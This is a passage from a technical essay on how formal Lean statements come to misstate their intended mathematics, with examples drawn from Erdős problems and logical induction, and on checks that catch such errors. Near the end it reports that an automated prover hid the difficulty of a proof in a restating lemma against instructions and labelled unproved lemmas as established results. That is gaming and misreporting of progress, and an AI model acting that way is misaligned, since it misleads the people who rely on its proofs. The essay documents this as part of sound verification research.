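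The code in the white paper uses a lighter tool named `TimeM`, which pairs the result of a computation with a count of its steps. The programmer marks by hand which steps to count. Barrett and colleagues use it to state that merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs at most about *n* log *n* comparisons for a list of *n* items. `TimeM` suits such theorems well, but it cannot define the class of efficient traders, because a programmer can return any value with a recorded step count of zero. If "efficient" meant "has a `TimeM` program with a small count", every trader would qualify, including the one that computes the day's prices in advance, and the existence theorem would be false. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a user could misplace the marks and that the tool cannot directly show that no algorithm solves a problem faster than a given bound. They intend to add explicit machine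 models later.

The choice between polynomial-time traders and an enumerable class therefore depends partly on what the libraries contain. The existence theorem for a computable list of traders needs little that Mathlib lacks, so someone could write it now. The polynomial-time version needs a machine model and many lemmas about running times, and an author who writes these alone may have to replace them once CSLib has its own. Infra-Bayesianism needs less groundwork because Mathlib covers measure theory and topology in depth, so most of the work is defining the theory's own objects and proving basic lemmas about them.

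## How a statement can be wrong when no proof has tested it

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means what its author intended, and a *misformalization* is one that compiles but is not faithful. The best data on these errors come from Formal Conjectures, whose contributors have fixed 291 of them. Firsching and colleagues sort the errors into three levels by origin. At the translation level, the source text is accurate and explicit, and the formalizer made the mistake. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but leaves out details. At the source level, the text itself does not say what its author intended.

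| Level | Type | What went wrong | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean parses an expression | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer changed the content, for example with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
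| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source left out hypotheses or conventions that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it, usually through typos | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contained a genuine mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, but the table covers only errors that someone noticed. A Lean expert can often repair a translation error by rereading the source, but repairing a source error takes someone who knows what the problem's author wanted to ask. Source errors therefore probably survive longer, and the table probably undercounts them.

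### Errors in translation

A misplaced bracket caused one of the syntactic errors. Erdős problem 1054 asks whether the limit superior of *f*(*n*)/*n* is infinite, which roughly means that the ratio keeps reaching arbitrarily large values as *n* grows. The formalizer closed the bracket after "= ∞" instead of before it. The formula then meant that *f*(*n*)/*n* equals infinity for infinitely many *n*, which is impossible because each ratio is finite. The file still compiled because Lean can take the limit superior of a sequence of propositions as well as of numbers.

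Semantic errors come from Lean's conventions. One contributor wrote the first line below to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The second line corrects it.

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)              -- wrong
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)    -- corrected
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and the coefficients past its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the first condition, that all its coefficients be odd. Any theorem that assumed this condition would have been vacuous.

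Another definition failed at *n* = 0. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements that are products of at most *n* generators stays below *C*·*n*^*d* for some constants *C* and *d*. The first Lean version required this bound for every natural number *n*, including 0. The only product of zero generators is the identity, so the count at 0 is 1, but *C*·0^*d* is 0 unless *d* is 0. If *d* is 0, the bound is constant, and only finite groups satisfy it. The definition therefore excluded the integers under addition, a standard example of polynomial growth. Checking that some group satisfied the definition would not have revealed the error, because every finite group did.

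A library name can mislead in the same way. Erdős problem 274 concerns ways to divide a group into shifted copies of its subgroups, and the formalizer used Mathlib's `Partition`. For subgroups, that definition requires only that the parts together generate the whole group, while the problem makes the stronger requirement that their union be the whole group.

Misrepresentation is the most common type, and it can happen without any quirk of Lean. Erdős problem 944 asks whether a graph with certain properties exists for all *k* ≥ 4 and *r* ≥ 1. The Lean file declared a set of vertices `V` near the top, and the theorem asked for a graph on `V` instead of letting the solver choose the vertices, so the answer could depend on `V`. A reviewer who read only the line with the theorem could easily have missed this. In another case, the formalizer left out one of the source's hypotheses, which made the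 statement false.

### Gaps and errors in the source

Mathematicians often leave out conditions that their readers will supply. A problem on the number theorist Ben Green's list takes two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers from 1 to *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 elements, and asks whether some sum of an element of *A* and an element of *B* must be composite. Green meant the question for sufficiently large *N*, but the first Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. That included *N* = 1, where both sets can be {1} and the only sum, 2, is prime.

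Erdős problem 918 asks for an infinite graph whose subgraphs of a certain smaller infinite size all need at most countably many colours. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes the symbol for "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős misreports the condition by omitting that symbol. A draft of the problem followed the 1969 paper, so it required every such subgraph to need infinitely many colours. No graph can satisfy this if a subgraph may leave out edges, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour.

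Attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 changed its informal version. Let *f* be a polynomial of degree *k* with integer coefficients that does not factor into polynomials of lower degree. A number is *m*-power-free if no *m*th power above 1 divides it. Erdős asked whether *f*(*n*) is (*k* − 2)-power-free for infinitely many *n*. An older wording, which primereboot's *Problem #978* reproduces, requires *k* to be above 2 and not a power of two. This allows *k* = 3, where the question becomes whether *f*(*n*) has no divisor above 1 for infinitely many *n*. If *f*(*n*) = *n*³ + 2, then *f*(*n*) has a divisor above 1 for every natural number *n*, so the literal answer is trivially no.

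An early Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* also allowed *k* = 3. A later version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* required *k* > 3, but it still had a hole. It ruled out polynomials for which some prime power *p*^(*k* − 1) divides every value, and the exponent should have been *k* − 2. Consider

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) + 8,

which has degree 5 and does not factor. The product of five consecutive integers is a multiple of 8, so 2³ divides every value of *f* and no value is 3-power-free. But no fourth power above 1 divides *f*(0) = 8, so *f* meets the hypothesis and refutes the statement. The refined informal problem that Firsching and colleagues quote has the exponent *k* − 2 and excludes this polynomial. The condition that *k* is not a power of two has an odd effect of its own, because it excludes *n*⁴ + 2, the example that the older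 wording gives as a special case. The Lean file therefore has to ask about *n*⁴ + 2 separately.

The only mathematical error in the table is in Erdős problem 728. As stated in the source, the problem was to find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n*, such that *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than *C* log *n*. For ε below 1, *a* = *b* = *n* works when *n* is large, because both products equal *n*!·*n*! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*, which is more than *C* log *n*. To make the problem interesting, the maintainers restricted ε to small values and capped *a* + *b* − *n* at *C*′ log *n*, for a constant *C*′ larger than *C*.

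According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the public website of Erdős problems still showed the trivial version when the Lean file already had the corrected one. Kevin Barreto later proved the corrected version with ChatGPT-5.2. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a formal proof of it by Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic. The result answers Erdős's question only to the extent that the added limit matches what he had in mind, and no proof can establish how well it does.

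Both the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 and its source had flaws. For a list of bases *d*, each at least 3, where the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over the list is at least 1, the problem asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most one number per base, each with only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the statement in Formal Conjectures, and it found a proof. Firsching and colleagues report that the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, so a proof that relied on it could have left the problem open. Aristotle's proof did not use the hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without it.

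Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean users' forum whether Aristotle's solution was a big deal. Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, confirmed that Erdős had asked the problem in at least one source, but explained that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version throughout and miswritten it in two problem collections from 1997. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has separate statements for sums of powers that start at *d*⁰ = 1 and for those that start at a higher power.

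Some problems have several reasonable readings. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe an AI system's work on part of problem 741, which mentions the "density" of a set of numbers. Density is the limiting share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set. If the share never converges, it still has upper and lower limits. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. For ambiguous problems in their benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the reading that best captured the spirit of the question, usually the hardest one. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but someone who formalizes an alignment conjecture would do better to state every serious reading, since the differences between them may matter for the application.

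### An audit of 100 statements

The 291 fixes do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain. Firsching and colleagues get closer to one by auditing 100 statements, which they had drawn at random from the entries not tagged as open and frozen as a test set. After combining later fixes with manual and AI-assisted checks, they found 14 unfaithful statements. They treat this as a lower bound, since the audit could have missed some.

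Seven of the 14 flawed statements differed slightly in meaning from the intended problems but were still valid and at least as hard. Four were unprovable as written, so anyone who tried to prove them would eventually get stuck. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of them had a trivial solution. These three are the most dangerous for someone relying on a theorem, because a correct proof would establish less than the theorem's name suggests.

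An error rate of 14 percent is high for a collection in which people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. With a sample of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent by chance alone. The sample included 43 test lemmas and basic facts about definitions, and almost all entries of those kinds in the repository have proofs. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, the error rate there would be about one in four. The audit did not cover open conjectures, which have no accepted solution to check the statement against.

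### What carries over to a new theory

Nearly all of these data come from number theory and combinatorics. Many people have used Mathlib's definitions of a prime number or a graph in proofs, and would have noticed if they were wrong. The definitions of `Trader` and `Exploits` in a formalization of logical induction have not been tested this way. An error in either one would also affect every theorem in the file, whereas a misplaced bracket in an Erdős problem usually makes only one statement wrong.

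Semantic errors should carry over most directly to alignment theorems, since they come from Lean and not from the subject. An example would be leaving the field `nonempty` out of the definition of a credal set. Implicit conventions also carry over, such as the consistency assumption behind the convergence theorem for logical inductors.

Misrepresentation probably becomes more common, because the author has more definitions to write. If a theorem depends on 12 new definitions, each with an independent 3 percent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error is about 31 percent. These figures are invented, and real errors are not independent, but the example shows how a low error rate per definition can produce a high one per theorem.

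Source errors may be rarer in theorems that already have a detailed proof on paper, since whoever wrote the proof had to use the hypotheses. Many Erdős problems were posed as questions in papers or problem collections, with no proof to test their wording. Open conjectures in alignment theory also lack proofs, and they have fewer potential readers than famous number theory problems, so their errors may last longer. The six types are therefore a useful checklist for alignment theory, but their proportions and the 14 percent figure are weak evidence of how often alignment statements will be wrong.

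### A criterion that no market can meet

A small slip in the logical induction criterion shows how much damage a wrong definition can do. Suppose that the author remembers exploitation as "unlimited profit" and leaves out the requirement that the value of the trader's holdings have a lower bound:

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation; this definition is wrong
def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Prices) (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
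  let V := {x | ∃ n w, Plausible w (D n) ∧ x = worth T P w n}
  ¬ BddAbove V
```

Take a sentence φ that the deductive process never decides, so that on every day φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. Let *p*ᵢ be its price on day *i*. One trader buys a share of φ every day, and another sells a share every day. After *n* days, the buyer's gain in a world where φ is true is

(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ),

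and the seller's gain in a world where φ is false is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

The two gains add up to *n*. If both stayed below some limit *M*, *n* would always be less than 2*M*, which is impossible. At least one gain therefore grows without limit, and that trader exploits the market under the wrong definition.

The argument works for any prices. If φ always costs 30 cents, for example, the traders stand as follows after 100 days:

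| Trader | Worlds where φ is true | Worlds where φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | gains $70 | loses $30 |
| Seller | loses $70 | gains $30 |

Both traders are only gambling on a question that nobody will ever answer. They can gain without limit in one kind of world and lose without limit in the other. They exploit the market under the wrong definition but not under the correct one.

Each trader places the same order every day, so both belong to any reasonable class of efficient traders. So no logical inductor can exist for a process that leaves a sentence undecided in this way. The paper's standard example, which lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, is such a process by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent.

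The existence theorem is now false, but it still compiles with a placeholder for its proof. Every theorem of the form "all logical inductors have property X" is now vacuously true for the processes that matter, because those processes have no logical inductors. For example, one could prove that prices converge for every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, but also that every such inductor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero forever.

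Even a complete proof of convergence would not reveal the mistake. The trader in the paper's proof makes unlimited gains, which is all the wrong definition requires, so someone could copy the argument into Lean and the kernel would accept it. The part about limited losses would go unused. Firsching and colleagues write that the risk of misformalization remains until there is a full proof, but here it would remain even after a full proof of convergence. The mistake would show up only when someone tried to prove existence, because that proof would fail.

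The opposite mistake is to make exploitation too difficult. Suppose the author replaces "has a lower bound" with "never falls below zero", so that a trader may not be at a loss in any plausible world on any day. Consider a market that treats every atom as an independent fair coin and updates its probabilities each day on what a consistent process has proved. Every order has an expected value of zero under the market's probabilities on the day a trader places it. A trader who starts with nothing and never has a loss in any plausible world therefore cannot have a gain in any of them, because its expected value would then be positive. No trader exploits this market, so it counts as a logical inductor under the changed definition.

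Existence is now easy to prove for consistent processes, but the market does not learn as the paper describes. It can keep an atom's price at 50 cents until the process proves something about the atom, even if the atom belongs to an obvious pattern of theorems. Provability induction, which requires the price to approach $1 before the proof arrives, is therefore false for this market. An author who proved only existence would have a kernel-checked theorem about markets that need not learn anything before the process proves it.

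## Testing definitions without completing the proof

Both wrong definitions of exploitation compile, and each allows a complete proof of one theorem from the paper. Proving the other theorem would expose the mistake, but so would much smaller checks. An author can run some of these checks while the definitions are still changing, while others need a finished statement or a second person who knows the theory.

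### Test lemmas on known cases

Suppose that the deductive process proves φ on day 1 and the market prices φ at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share of φ a day should exploit this market, and a trader who never trades should not exploit any market.

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
def half : Prices := fun _ _ => 1 / 2
-- buyer φ : the trader who buys one share of φ every day
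-- idle    : the trader who never places an order

theorem buyer_exploits (D : DeductiveProcess) (φ : Sentence)
    (h : φ ∈ D 0)          -- Lean's day 0 is the paper's day 1
    (hw : ∀ n, ∃ w, Plausible w (D n)) :
    Exploits (buyer φ) half D

theorem idle_does_not_exploit (P : Prices) (D : DeductiveProcess) :
    ¬ Exploits idle P D
```

The listing leaves out the proofs, which are short. Since φ is in the first set of theorems and the sets only grow, φ is true in every plausible world on every day. Each share adds 50 cents, so after 100 days the buyer's holdings are worth $50 in every plausible world. Their value has a lower bound but no upper bound, as the definition requires. The idle trader's holdings are always worth nothing, so their value has an upper bound.

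Suppose the author's definition ranges over all worlds instead of only the plausible ones. In a world where φ is false, the buyer's holdings are worth −$50 after 100 days and keep losing value. The buyer then no longer counts as exploiting the market, so `buyer_exploits` is false, and its proof fails at the lower bound, where the error is. The test reveals the error because it covers every φ. An author who tested only "A or not A" would miss it, because that sentence is true in every world.

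Without the hypothesis `hw`, the test is false for a process that contradicts itself. An author who left it out would discover the consistency assumption, which is easy to miss in the convergence theorem, when a proof of a few lines failed.

These two tests miss both wrong definitions from the logical induction example, but two more tests catch them. In the first, the process never decides φ, so the buyer is only gambling and should not exploit the market. In the second, the process proves φ on day 100, so the buyer should exploit the market despite the early losses.

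| Definition of exploitation | φ proved on day 1: buyer exploits | No trades: trader does not exploit | φ never decided: buyer does not exploit | φ proved on day 100: buyer exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | true | true | true | true |
| Ranges over all worlds | **false** | true | true | **false** |
| Omits the lower bound | true | true | **false** | true |
| Forbids any value below zero | true | true | true | **false** |
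| Omits the unlimited gain | true | **false** | true | true |

The tests that require exploitation catch definitions that are too strict in the case at hand, and the tests that forbid it catch definitions that are too loose. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about whole statements. A tester who checks only a statement's consequences will miss one that is too strong, because it still implies everything the intended statement implies. A tester who checks only what implies the statement will miss one that is too weak.

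All four tests use a constant price, so they would also pass if `worth` subtracted today's price instead of the price on the day of purchase. A direct calculation catches that mistake. If a trader buys one share at 40 cents and the price then rises to 60, the holdings should be worth 60 cents in a world where the sentence is true, but the mistaken definition gives 40. Lean can often prove such facts by computing them, for example with its `decide` command.

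A test can also reveal a choice that a definition hides, such as the topology behind `IsClosed` in the definition of a credal set. The author can add a lemma stating that the set of distributions that assign probability zero to the outcome 0 is not closed. The lemma is true under the weak topology, which the theory needs, and false under total variation.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures encourage contributors to add proved tests and basic facts for every new definition. For the density of a set of whole numbers, for example, the repository includes a proof that a set is at least as dense as any of its subsets and a calculation of the density of the even numbers. Firsching and colleagues report that the 2,144 tests and 608 basic facts make up 36.4 percent of the repository, and that about 98 percent of each are proved there.

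Sources vary widely around this average. Statements from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences include about four supporting statements (tests, basic facts and textbook results) for every research problem, probably because a sequence has known values to check against. The Erdős problems have about one supporting statement for every four research problems. An alignment theorem is more like an Erdős problem, since nobody has a table of correct values for `Exploits`, so the author has to invent test cases.

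### A witness for the hypotheses

The next check is to construct an example that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, which shows that the theorem is not vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a case where nobody had done this. A competition problem in an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of formal combinatorics problems, concerned an infinite word with a given minimal period. The formal version of "minimal" implied that 0 is not a period of the word, but in Lean every word has period 0. An AI model proved the theorem from this contradiction. Trying to construct a word that met the hypotheses would have revealed the same problem.

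The work needed to construct a witness varies greatly between hypotheses. A deductive process that satisfies `hw` takes only a few lines to define, since it can be one that never proves anything. But the convergence theorem also assumes that `P` is a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders, and the existence of such a `P` is the paper's main theorem.

A quicker test uses a class of only two traders. One buys a share in a sentence that the process never decides every day, and the other sells one every day. Prices fixed at 50 cents are a logical inductor for this class, because each trader faces unlimited losses in some plausible world. If the definition omits the lower bound, no prices satisfy it, because at least one of the traders always gains without limit in some plausible world. The author would discover in an afternoon that the definition is too demanding, without building the market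 from the paper.

A witness can also be too simple to expose a faulty definition. Every finite group satisfied the faulty definition of polynomial growth in Formal Conjectures, and a credal set with a single distribution satisfies almost any condition. The witness should be an object the theory is meant to describe, such as the credal set for a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

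Even substantial projects skip this check when the objects are hard to build. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a Lean formalization in differential geometry that takes several published results as hypotheses. It acknowledges that its geometric definitions could be empty. Constructing known examples, called Wolf spaces, in Lean would rule this out, but nobody has done so.

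### Two definitions of the same notion

An author can define a notion in two different ways and prove that the definitions agree. In logical induction, exploitation can be defined with sets or with explicit quantifiers, worlds can assign values to every sentence or only to atoms, and holdings can be defined with or without a cash term. Each proof of agreement takes more work than a test lemma but covers every case. For example, if `worth` used a price from the wrong day, the proof would expose the error as long as the version with a cash term used the right day's price.

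The comparison should be between definitions, not finished theorems. As *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains, a prover that can prove two theorems separately can also prove that each implies the other, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about triangles. This problem gets worse as provers improve. In one experiment in the paper, a language model proved that each statement implied the other in about two in five non-equivalent pairs, under two of the four prompts tested.

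*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) raises the related objection that two propositions can be logically equivalent even when their premises, conclusions and objects do not correspond. Its method therefore compares the parts of a statement as well as the whole.

If two people formalize the existence theorem for logical inductors and both versions are true, the versions are equivalent no matter how differently they define a trader, so proving the equivalence shows very little. Proving that their definitions of `Exploits` agree for every trader, market and process shows much more, because exploitation holds in some cases and fails in others.

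This check is reliable only to the extent that the two definitions are written independently. Someone who remembers exploitation as "unlimited profit" will leave the lower bound out of both definitions and will still be able to prove that they agree.

### Automated attempts at a proof, a disproof and a contradiction

An automated prover can try to prove a finished statement, prove its negation, or derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. The author has to pay for the computing time and read the output.

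If a theorem has a sound proof on paper, a disproof of its formal version means that the formalization is wrong. A contradiction derived from the hypotheses means that the statement is vacuous. A proof is harder to interpret, because a statement that is too weak can also be proved. When a prover settles an open conjecture, the first thing to suspect is an error in the statement. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore requires that any accepted solution to one of the 90 open problems in its benchmark trigger a review of the statement before anyone claims a discovery.

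Firsching and colleagues run AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, on new submissions and regularly across the whole repository. When they inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. For instance, one attempted repair of Erdős problem 918 considered only induced subgraphs, which keep every edge of the original graph between their vertices. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version too, which helped the maintainers trace the error to a missing "at most" in the source. These runs have found errors of every type in the maintainers' taxonomy, whereas test lemmas mainly catch mistakes in edge cases.

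Automated checks that need much less computation can run first. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, flags suspicious statements using eleven patterns, most of which a simple text search can detect. One pattern is "there exists an *x* such that True", which compiles but has no content.

Yao and colleagues ran automated tests on the Lean statements in their benchmark of 200 research-level problems, 110 of which have solutions dating from 2026. They took 93 of the statements unchanged from Formal Conjectures, adapted 47 and wrote 60 themselves. They ran four of Lean's standard proof commands, `decide`, `simp`, `omega` and `aesop`, on every statement, and for yes-or-no questions they tried both answers. The commands did not prove or refute any of the statements.

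That result excludes only crude errors. The same commands would probably not have found the polynomial that refutes an early version of Erdős problem 978. Yao and colleagues have better evidence for 50 of the solved problems. For each, they obtained a proof of the exact Lean statement, either from a public Lean proof or by recomputing a finite object such as a counterexample. Those 50 statements are therefore at least provable with the published solution's answer.

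When a prover finds nothing, the author usually learns little, but repeated failure can be a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI agent's own review. One statement used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that is not monotone. The agent kept leaving the placeholder `sorry` in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The project now recommends that people review each target statement before any proof attempt, and recheck it if a placeholder persists.

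In a more ambitious attack, the Lebrun–Salamon team gave a GPT-6 Astra agent several hours to prove a stronger result than they believed reachable, or to find a counterexample to one of the published results that the formalization assumed. The agent did not prove the stronger result, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. Turning those errors into a formal contradiction in Lean would have been difficult, so a search for contradictions alone might have missed them. The team then replaced the assumed results one by one with Lean proofs.

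An author could test the definition of logical induction in the same way, by asking a prover to show that no logical inductor exists for a process that leaves some sentence undecided. If the definition omits the lower bound, the proof needs only two traders, one that always buys and one that always sells, and a good prover might well find it. The flaw in the definition that forbids any value below zero is harder to expose, because the prover would have to disprove provability induction by coming up with the market that treats every atom as a fair coin.

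### Translation back into prose

A language model can translate a formal statement into English, and a second model can compare the translation with the source. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses this method in formalizing a reference work, the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. The translator receives the statement and every definition it uses, but no comments, so it cannot copy a description of the intended meaning. The second model receives the English translation, the original equation and a list of conditions from earlier in the source.

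The method works well for errors that are visible in the text. If the definition of exploitation omits the lower bound, the translation should omit it too, and the judge can compare that with the paper's "bounded below, but not bounded above". The method works much less well for errors in Lean's background conventions. For example, the credal set definition translates naturally as "a closed, convex set of distributions" under either topology, so the translation would match the source even if the topology were wrong.

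The models can also miss a contradiction. They rated the formal version of the library's entry for equation 7.13.5 as faithful, but a later review of its proof showed that two of its hypotheses, both about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, contradicted each other. Mei and Douglas responded with a *vacuity check*, which replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with an arbitrary proposition and recompiles the proof. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, probably because the hypotheses contradict each other. This check needs a finished proof, so someone who has formalized only the statement has to use a prover to look for a contradiction instead.

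Mei and Douglas also test formulas numerically, by comparing both sides of an identity at sample points. They combined all these checks with a direct comparison by a model and tested the combination on 471 statements, 289 of them wrong. The combination accepted 5 of the wrong statements. On their own, GPT-5.5 accepted 28 and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 72. But the combination also flagged 82 of the 182 correct statements, while GPT-5.5 flagged 32 and Opus flagged 22.

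That trade makes sense for a single important theorem, where a false alarm takes up an hour of someone's time. For a library of thousands, false alarms would take up a great deal of time. Some of the wrong statements were deliberate alterations modelled on earlier mistakes, and all 471 concern special functions, where numerical tests work unusually well. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems in analysis, algebra and topology, the combination accepted 14 of 204 wrong statements, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 26.

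### Expert review and the tools that shorten it

Experts review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and Mathlib maintainers and other specialists checked the general setup and the initial problems before the first release. The later audit still found 14 unfaithful statements in 100, so expert review misses many errors even in well-known mathematics. Few people know both Lean and logical induction, so a reviewer may have to work with the author, with the reviewer reading the paper and the author explaining the code.

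AI reviewers are a partial substitute. Yao and colleagues gave each statement to two AI agents. One compared it with the source clause by clause, and the other looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. After at most two rounds of repairs, the agents found no problems in 139 of the 200 statements, one agent noted a minor problem in 38, and both did in 23. Neither found a problem that had to be fixed. This is a much better record than the 14 errors in Formal Conjectures, but the agents may have missed errors that people would have caught.

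A human reviewer first has to know which declarations to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that draws the dependencies of a Lean project and picks out the declarations that can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. The selection algorithm, Lean Compass, starts from the theorem's statement and follows everything it mentions, then everything those definitions mention, and so on. It ignores whatever appears only in a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof, but keeps whatever appears in the body of a definition, because the body can change the meaning.

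For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduces 227 declarations to 14. Yanahama and Sannai tried the tool on six projects:

| Project | Average reduction | Range across theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 88.1–99.7% |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 89.1–99.0% |
| PhysLib, a physics library | 69.0% | 37.0–96.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, six milestones | 59.8% | 30.4–96.8% |
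| XMSS, a digital signature scheme | 27.3% | 11.1–51.1% |

The tool saves work by leaving out proofs, so it saves less when definitions make up more of the formalization. A statement-only formalization has few proofs to leave out, so the tool would save its reviewer even less than in the signature project. For the existence theorem in logical induction, the list would include sentences, worlds, features, traders, `worth`, `Exploits`, the computability conditions and everything `PolyTime` depends on.

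A complete list is still useful. If the author had defined a separate type of distributions with its own topology, that topology should appear on the list, even though a reader cannot see it in the theorem. Yanahama and Sannai treat Mathlib as correct, and they counted declarations but did not measure how long people need to review them.

Someone who formalizes a whole paper also has to keep track of which results the Lean files really contain. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, describe LeanTrail, a tool that compares a paper with its Lean repository item by item. A search program picks up to 20 candidate declarations for each definition or theorem in the paper, and a language model judges whether any of them states the same result. A separate program follows the dependencies to look for `sorry`. The model never sees the outcome, so it cannot mistake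 an unproved result for a proved one. Each item ends in one of five states:

- *Formalized*: a faithful statement with a complete proof.
- *Statement only*: a faithful statement without a complete proof.
- *Partial*: a version that differs in substance from the paper's.
- *Blueprint only*: a faithful version that exists only in the project's written plan.
- *Missing*: no match.

One *Partial* item shows the kind of error the tool is meant to find. In the paper, a theorem about sets without three evenly spaced numbers uses a single constant *c* that works for every set. The Lean version introduces *c* after the set, so *c* may be different for each set. This makes the Lean theorem weaker, although the two versions differ only in the order of their symbols.

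Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects, running it three times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and three times with GPT-6 Sol. It assigned the right state to 91.8 percent of items with Gemini and 92.5 percent with GPT-6 Sol. Gemini overstated the coverage of 4.4 percent of items, and 17.9 percent of the items it reported as *Formalized* were not. GPT-6 Sol never overstated coverage, but it recognized only 52.4 percent of the *Formalized* items because it treated harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold, as meaningful.

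GPT-6 Sol's errors are preferable for an author who wants to avoid false confidence. But these figures come from small samples, since only 7 of the 98 items were *Formalized* and 5 were *Statement only*. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm every *Formalized* verdict. The model also receives little of the code inside definitions, so it could miss a mistake in the formula for `worth` if the theorem itself reads correctly.

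### Errors that no partial check can catch

Each of these checks compares the formal statement with a known case, a second definition, the source text or a reviewer's understanding. If both sides contain the same misunderstanding, the check passes anyway. For example, an author who believes that exploitation means unlimited profit may write the test about the undecided sentence backwards, so that it requires the buyer to exploit the market, and the faulty definition then passes. An outside reviewer can catch such an error, but only if they did not learn the theory from the author.

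Tests also cover only the cases that someone thought of. A definition can agree with the right one in every tested case and differ in the one case the main proof depends on. For example, under the tree version of `Feature`, the orders of the trader in the paper's convergence proof grow too long to write out in polynomial time. All four test lemmas still pass, since their traders place the same simple order every day or none at all. Back-translation gives the same list of operations as the paper. A prover that fails to prove convergence gives no explanation, and a reviewer who compares the definitions line by line has no reason to work out the length of an expression that appears only in the proof.

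A test lemma stating that this trader runs in polynomial time would reveal the problem. But to think of that lemma, the author must have followed the convergence proof far enough to know which trader the proof uses, and proving the lemma is one of the hardest parts of the full formalization.

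## Formal statements as targets for automated provers

At the statement stage, an author has a file with imports, definitions and a theorem whose proof is the placeholder `sorry`. An automated prover starts from this file and does not need a proof on paper. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes how one such system, AlphaProof Nexus, fills in the proof. In its basic form, a language model edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and the model uses any error message to make the next edit. If a round ends with a placeholder still in the file, the model adds a note on the lessons from that round, and the next round starts from there. The full version runs ten of these loops per attempt. The loops share a pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks, and they can send single lemmas to AlphaProof, which returns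 a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.

In a sample run, the system worked on Erdős problem 125, which is whether the sums a + b have positive lower density when a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The model guessed that the answer was no, split the proof into four lemmas and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three. The model then broke the remaining lemma, which contained most of the difficulty, into smaller steps. These were to find a power of 3 close to a power of 4 and then to bound the gaps between sums at that scale. AlphaProof proved those too, which left no placeholders in the file.

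Unsuccessful runs also leave behind files that look like proof skeletons. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best partial proofs for a sample of unsolved problems. The model often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other files, the model added comments calling the unproved lemmas established results, though nobody had published them. A skeleton from a prover is therefore little evidence of progress until someone has read the lemmas that still contain `sorry`.

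### Confirming that the statement has not changed

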